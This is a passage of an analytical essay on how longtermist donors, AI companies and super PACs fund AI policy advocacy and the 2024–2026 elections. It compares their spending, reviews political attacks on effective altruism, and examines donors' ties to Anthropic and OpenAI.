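A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several days or weekends and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp proposed such assemblies for policies on existential risk. An assembly could compare the donors' priorities with the government's official list of risks and recommend how to divide a limited budget between them. Because its members would have time to learn about the subject, their answers would be more informative than those from a quick poll.

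Citizens' assemblies meant to correct donors' influence can be subject to it themselves, because someone has to fund them and choose the experts. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people in 2020 at the request of House of Commons committees, received most of its budget from two charitable foundations. If longtermist donors funded an assembly on AI and their grantees gave most of the evidence, critics could reasonably distrust the result. Public funding would help, as would having people who disagree with one another choose the witnesses.

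Sharing control among donors does not give a vote to the other people their decisions affect. Saunders-Hastings describes giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and decide together how to spend it, as "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies. The same criticism applies to proposals for effective altruists to control their movement's funds collectively.

#### What donors can do themselves

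Lechterman suggests some steps donors could take without waiting for new laws. They could treat their programmes as demonstrations and let the public decide whether to continue them, and they could pay for less powerful groups to speak for themselves. He also thinks advocacy is easier to defend when it counteracts a powerful interest that already distorts the debate, such as tobacco companies marketing in poor countries.

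It is difficult to help the less powerful speak when a catastrophe would affect everyone, but donors could fund nurses, laboratory workers and people in the countries most exposed to a pandemic to take part in debates that specialists now dominate. They could also fund capable opponents of their own proposals, so that officials hear strong objections before they decide. An essay prize helps a little with this, but a permanent organization would help much more if it had its own endowment and was free to tell legislators that its founder is wrong.

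## Industry money, political opponents and the charge of a double standard

Funders and advocates often reply that critics single out philanthropists while technology companies spend more to influence the same officials. Companies probably do spend more on federal lobbying. It is less clear that they spent more on the 2026 elections, in which political committees that favour AI safeguards outspent their industry opponents, according to the most detailed count. Nobody can fully compare the two groups' gifts to think tanks, because companies don't have to publish most of theirs.

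Even an accurate comparison of spending would rebut only some of the charges. If companies outspend a foundation ten to one, the foundation's grantees may still depend on it, and officials may still not know who paid for the advice they hear. The comparison matters most to whether the advocacy is legitimate, because Lechterman's defence of advocacy that counteracts a powerful interest is stronger if AI companies dominate the debate.

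### How the spending compares

| Channel | Technology companies and investors | Longtermist donors and safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2025 | Meta $5.8M, Nvidia $1.9M, Anthropic $1.01M, OpenAI $0.92M | No published total |
| AI-focused super PACs, 2026 cycle | $27.9M | $44.4M, including groups with no longtermist aims |
| Think tanks and fellowships | No published total | $97M to CSET (2019–21), over $15M to RAND (2023), $11.8M to Horizon (2022–24) |

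The lobbying figures come from Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The election figures come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics that uses Transformer's database of federal filings.

#### Lobbying

The four companies spent $9.6 million on lobbying in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI both set records, and Nvidia's spending had risen from $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier.

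The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders proposed a total of $2.9 million in 2025 for three American groups that campaign on AI: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the AI Policy Institute. Meta spent about twice that on lobbying in one quarter. The groups have other donors, but they also spend money on polls, publicity and research.

Meta lobbies on competition, taxes and children's safety online as well as AI, and its reports don't break down the spending by subject. Anthropic is also hard to classify, because it spent more than OpenAI but often asks for rules that safety groups want too. Counting Anthropic with the industry makes the industry's spending look bigger, even though some of Anthropic's lobbying helps the safety groups.

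#### Think tanks

The donors' spending looks much larger if the comparison includes think tanks. One grantee, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had about $16 million a year if it spread Open Philanthropy's $97 million over six years. That is fairly close to the $23 million or so a year that Meta, the biggest spender among these companies, would spend on lobbying at its late-2025 rate.

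But this comparison is flawed, because most of a think tank's money pays for research that no official will read, while a lobbyist's fee pays for contact with officials and the work behind it. The proper comparison would be with companies' own gifts to think tanks. Company foundations have to list their grants, but a company that gives directly from its own budget usually doesn't have to. Some of these direct gifts are public, such as the money technology companies gave for the first AAAS fellowships in AI.

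#### What the totals leave out

A dollar can have more effect on a neglected subject than on a crowded one. The first briefing a senator hears on engineered viruses could put the subject on her agenda, while a sixth company's briefing on data centres may add little. Longtermist donors look for neglected subjects, so they may have more influence per dollar than companies do.

Companies also have influence that foundations lack and that doesn't appear in any spending total. They employ voters, build data centres in legislators' districts and sell to the government. Their executives can call the White House. Transformer noted in the same newsletter that President Trump cited a call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as one reason he decided not to send the National Guard to San Francisco.

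A researcher also can't tell who has more influence by counting victories. Much of the industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress dropped the proposal in July 2025. In *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Transformer's editor admitted that less than 24 hours before the deal behind the proposal collapsed, he had written that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". State officials and child-safety campaigners had also fought the proposal, so AI safety groups can't claim sole credit.

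### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks led the fight over AI.

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to override state rules.

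Its rival, Public First, wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for a network's policy staff and research, the network can keep more of its other donations for campaigns.

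#### Who spent more

Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, 61% of it by the side that favours safeguards. That side includes groups that longtermists neither founded nor control. Guardrails Alliance, for example, gets money from teachers' unions and from people who work in AI. It objects mainly to the industry's power and says it aims to make the industry's money "politically toxic".

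Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, found in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. It counts Anthropic as part of the industry. If the total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, the other donors gave about $140 million, several times Gage's figure for spending by Leading the Future's side.

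The two totals differ partly because one covers gifts and the other covers spending that committees reported for or against particular candidates. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election. Reported spending can also be incomplete. In the South Carolina Senate race, federal records showed $3.2 million in spending by the network, while press reports gave a figure of $4.8 million.

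A researcher could also include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Musk had given at least $276 million to help Republicans since July. That is almost four times what all the AI-focused super PACs spent. But Musk has many reasons to support Republicans, and nobody can say how much of the money concerned AI. Shultz also found that the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had begun giving to Republican causes, so gifts from Anthropic's founders don't all help one party.

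Advocates of safeguards can say that the industry raised more, while their opponents can say that the safety side spent more on candidates. Neither side can fairly describe the contest as philanthropists against companies, because much of the safety side's money came from a leading AI company and employees of such companies.

#### What the money achieved

The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their combined spending on primaries, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. He later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

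The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Candidates whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats won. The AI and cryptocurrency industries' committees together spent $250 million, and White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of their combined money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

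Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By Gage's account, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered: the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counted only South Carolina as competitive. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

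Public First's Democratic candidates won and its Republican ones mostly lost, which suggests a simpler explanation, since a strong Democratic year would produce that result even if the money had no effect. Gage gives the same warning about Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together. All 11 of their targets lost, but most were Republicans. That total counts Senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is the only target whose defeat a swing to the Democrats can't explain.

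In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hashim nevertheless judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a voter who cares about data centres might have chosen the same party anyway. The ballot measures were more about electricity, water and land than catastrophe, so they aren't a mandate for longtermist priorities.

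Hashim also expects the results to make legislators less afraid of industry super PACs. He thinks Congress may now pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it. If he is right, the money influences legislators mainly through their fear of being targeted. A member of Congress who saw $21.3 million go into one primary might drop an AI bill, and no filing would record the decision. Hashim's publication gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is a reason to check his optimism against other accounts, though Gage reaches similar conclusions about who won and lost.

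Election spending is harder to defend against the democratic objection than research grants, because a donor who pays for campaign ads helps choose the officials who will judge the research. Advocates who object to Leading the Future on these grounds have to explain why Public First is different. They can say it offsets a larger opponent, but whether the opponent is larger depends on which of the totals they use.

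### How opponents have used the charges

#### Ted Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland for documents on whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act covers people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government or organization. They must register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and who pays them.

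Cruz set out his evidence in his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The centre had commented on American AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington. It was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the two also collaborated on research. A draft government guide to managing the misuse of AI cited the centre several times.

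This is good evidence that the centre tried to influence American policy, which it did openly, but weaker evidence that it broke the Act. The Act applies when someone acts under a foreign principal's direction or with money that comes largely from one. A shared conference doesn't show that the British government directed or paid for the centre's lobbying. Cruz might have had a better argument about the centre's American branch, because it could be acting for its British parent. He called the branch a shell with a "virtual office". He also argued that the Act's exemption for academic work did not apply to a group that advocates policies.

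The centre replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately respond to questions (FedScoop, *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). There seems to be no public sign that the department took action against the centre.

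Cruz blamed European governments and never mentioned effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, which had funded the centre and would have been the first target for a critic of donor influence. He accused the centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics on the left usually complain that longtermists pay too little attention to those subjects.

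#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. The company was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop it from changing its corporate structure, and it wanted to know whether he was backing its critics.

One subpoena went to Encode. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought it to his home and that OpenAI also wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

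OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it was acting alone. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, publicly disagreed with his employer and said the episode "doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk's money, which could have mattered to the lawsuit, better than it fits the request for messages about the California bill. Critics of poor disclosure may sympathize with OpenAI's first question, but a subpoena is a bad way to get the public an answer. The documents go to the lawyers who requested them, and a nonprofit with a few employees has to pay a lawyer to respond.

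#### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write or apply rules in its favour. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs are roughly fixed. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%.

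Amodei replied by defending Anthropic's commitment to "American AI leadership" and stressing where the company agreed with the Trump administration. He also noted that it had supported exemptions for smaller companies. The California law Anthropic endorsed that year puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for these limits is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's accusation, since a company trying to crush start-ups would not want to exempt them.

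Anthropic could still benefit in other ways. Strict limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese rivals, and a reputation for safety may attract customers. But a policy can be good for the public even if it is profitable for a company that supports it. To show regulatory capture, Sacks would need an example of Anthropic getting a rule that helped it at the public's expense.

#### The campaign of September 2026

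The attacks widened in September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned loudly about the dangers of AI. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, said that groups with links to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Fox News relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign and said that Coefficient Giving was planning a $1 billion push on AI (Mizell, 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*).

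The sum matches Manifund's estimate of what Coefficient will give to AI safety in 2026, but much of Coefficient's money will pay for technical research. A selection effect alone could lead groups to repeat the same message without coordinating. To prove a coordinated campaign, a critic would need evidence of messages or meetings in which the groups planned it.

Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attempt doesn't seem to have worked. In a Politico poll she cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

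Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, makes the double-standard reply in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026). He argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, while the money behind that claim gets little attention. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

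Johnston's complaint about hidden industry money has some support. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, which reported the payments. Transformer reported that Build American AI, a group allied with Leading the Future, boasted of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) noted that the directors of another group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm.

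### What different critics want

The critics of longtermist money have different aims. Sacks and Leading the Future want fewer rules for AI developers, or at least fewer state rules. They would have most of what they want from the dispute if longtermist donors stopped funding advocacy.

Scholars who study AI's present harms want more regulation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded a research institute on AI's social effects after leaving Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) grew out of the same ideas as longtermism. They trace some of those ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, talk of future catastrophe makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are and distracts from harm to workers and minorities. They would rather companies built narrow systems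 that engineers can properly test.

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that criticizes the technology industry, similarly asks whose interests the focus on artificial general intelligence serves. It calls the idea "the argument to end all other arguments" because such a momentous goal seems to take priority over everything else. Given how much AI can now do, the institute's doubts that such systems are near are now less convincing than its question about who benefits.

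Other critics on the left care most about wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified hoarding money and power. The Campaign Legal Center wants to end the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections, a remedy that would apply to every side.

Critics within effective altruism mostly share the goal of preventing catastrophes. Carla Zoe Cremer and *Doing EA Better*, for example, argue that funders should tolerate more dissent and share more power because this would lead to better decisions.

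These critics contradict one another about the money's overall effect on AI companies. Sacks thinks it is stifling the industry, while Gebru and Torres think the ideas behind it help to promote the industry. Both sides could still be right that a few donors pay for a large share of the advocacy, since that claim is about grants rather than their effect.

#### Why motives don't settle the matter

A critic who profits from weak regulation can still make a true accusation. Georgetown's records of Ben Buchanan's White House assignment show the same thing whether a supporter or an opponent of AI regulation obtained them. Rejecting the records because a conservative newspaper published them would mean judging the claim by its source when better evidence is available.

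Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. If a trade group would accuse an advocate of hiding funding whether or not it was true, the accusation alone is not evidence. A bank record is still evidence when the trade group produces it, but a hostile critic may choose which records to publish, so readers should ask what the critic left out.

The same standard applies to the other side. Johnston has been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see its rivals, but their claims about Leading the Future depend on the filings. The double-standard reply is itself a claim about motives. If Sacks objects to Moskovitz's money and not to Andreessen's, the reply can show that he is inconsistent, but it can't show that officials know who funds the think tanks that brief them.

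### Funders' ties to AI companies

The reply is strongest if philanthropists, unlike companies, have nothing to gain from the policies they support. But some of the largest longtermist donors have had close ties to AI companies.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky had two housemates from OpenAI, one of whom was Dario Amodei. He later married Amodei's sister Daniela, now the president of Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Scribner cites Time magazine, which found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

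Even a small stake in an AI company could be worth more than a donor's entire advocacy budget. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.2% stake would be worth $3 billion. If a new law raised the share price by 1%, the donor would gain $30 million. This example is invented, but it shows why disclosing grants isn't enough if a donor also holds shares.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna removed the ordinary financial motive when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. A conflict of interest remains, because a higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend on causes the couple care about.

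A stake in Anthropic is also weak evidence of a donor's motives, since strict safety rules could lower the company's value as easily as raise it. The better test is whether donors support policies that would hurt the company. Tallinn's priorities, such as speed limits on AI development, could cost Anthropic a great deal, and a donor trying to enrich himself through his grants would probably choose different policies. Employees and founders who give away Anthropic shares will face the same test on a much larger scale, particularly if their grantees call for a pause in training that would sharply reduce the value of the shares they have yet to donate.
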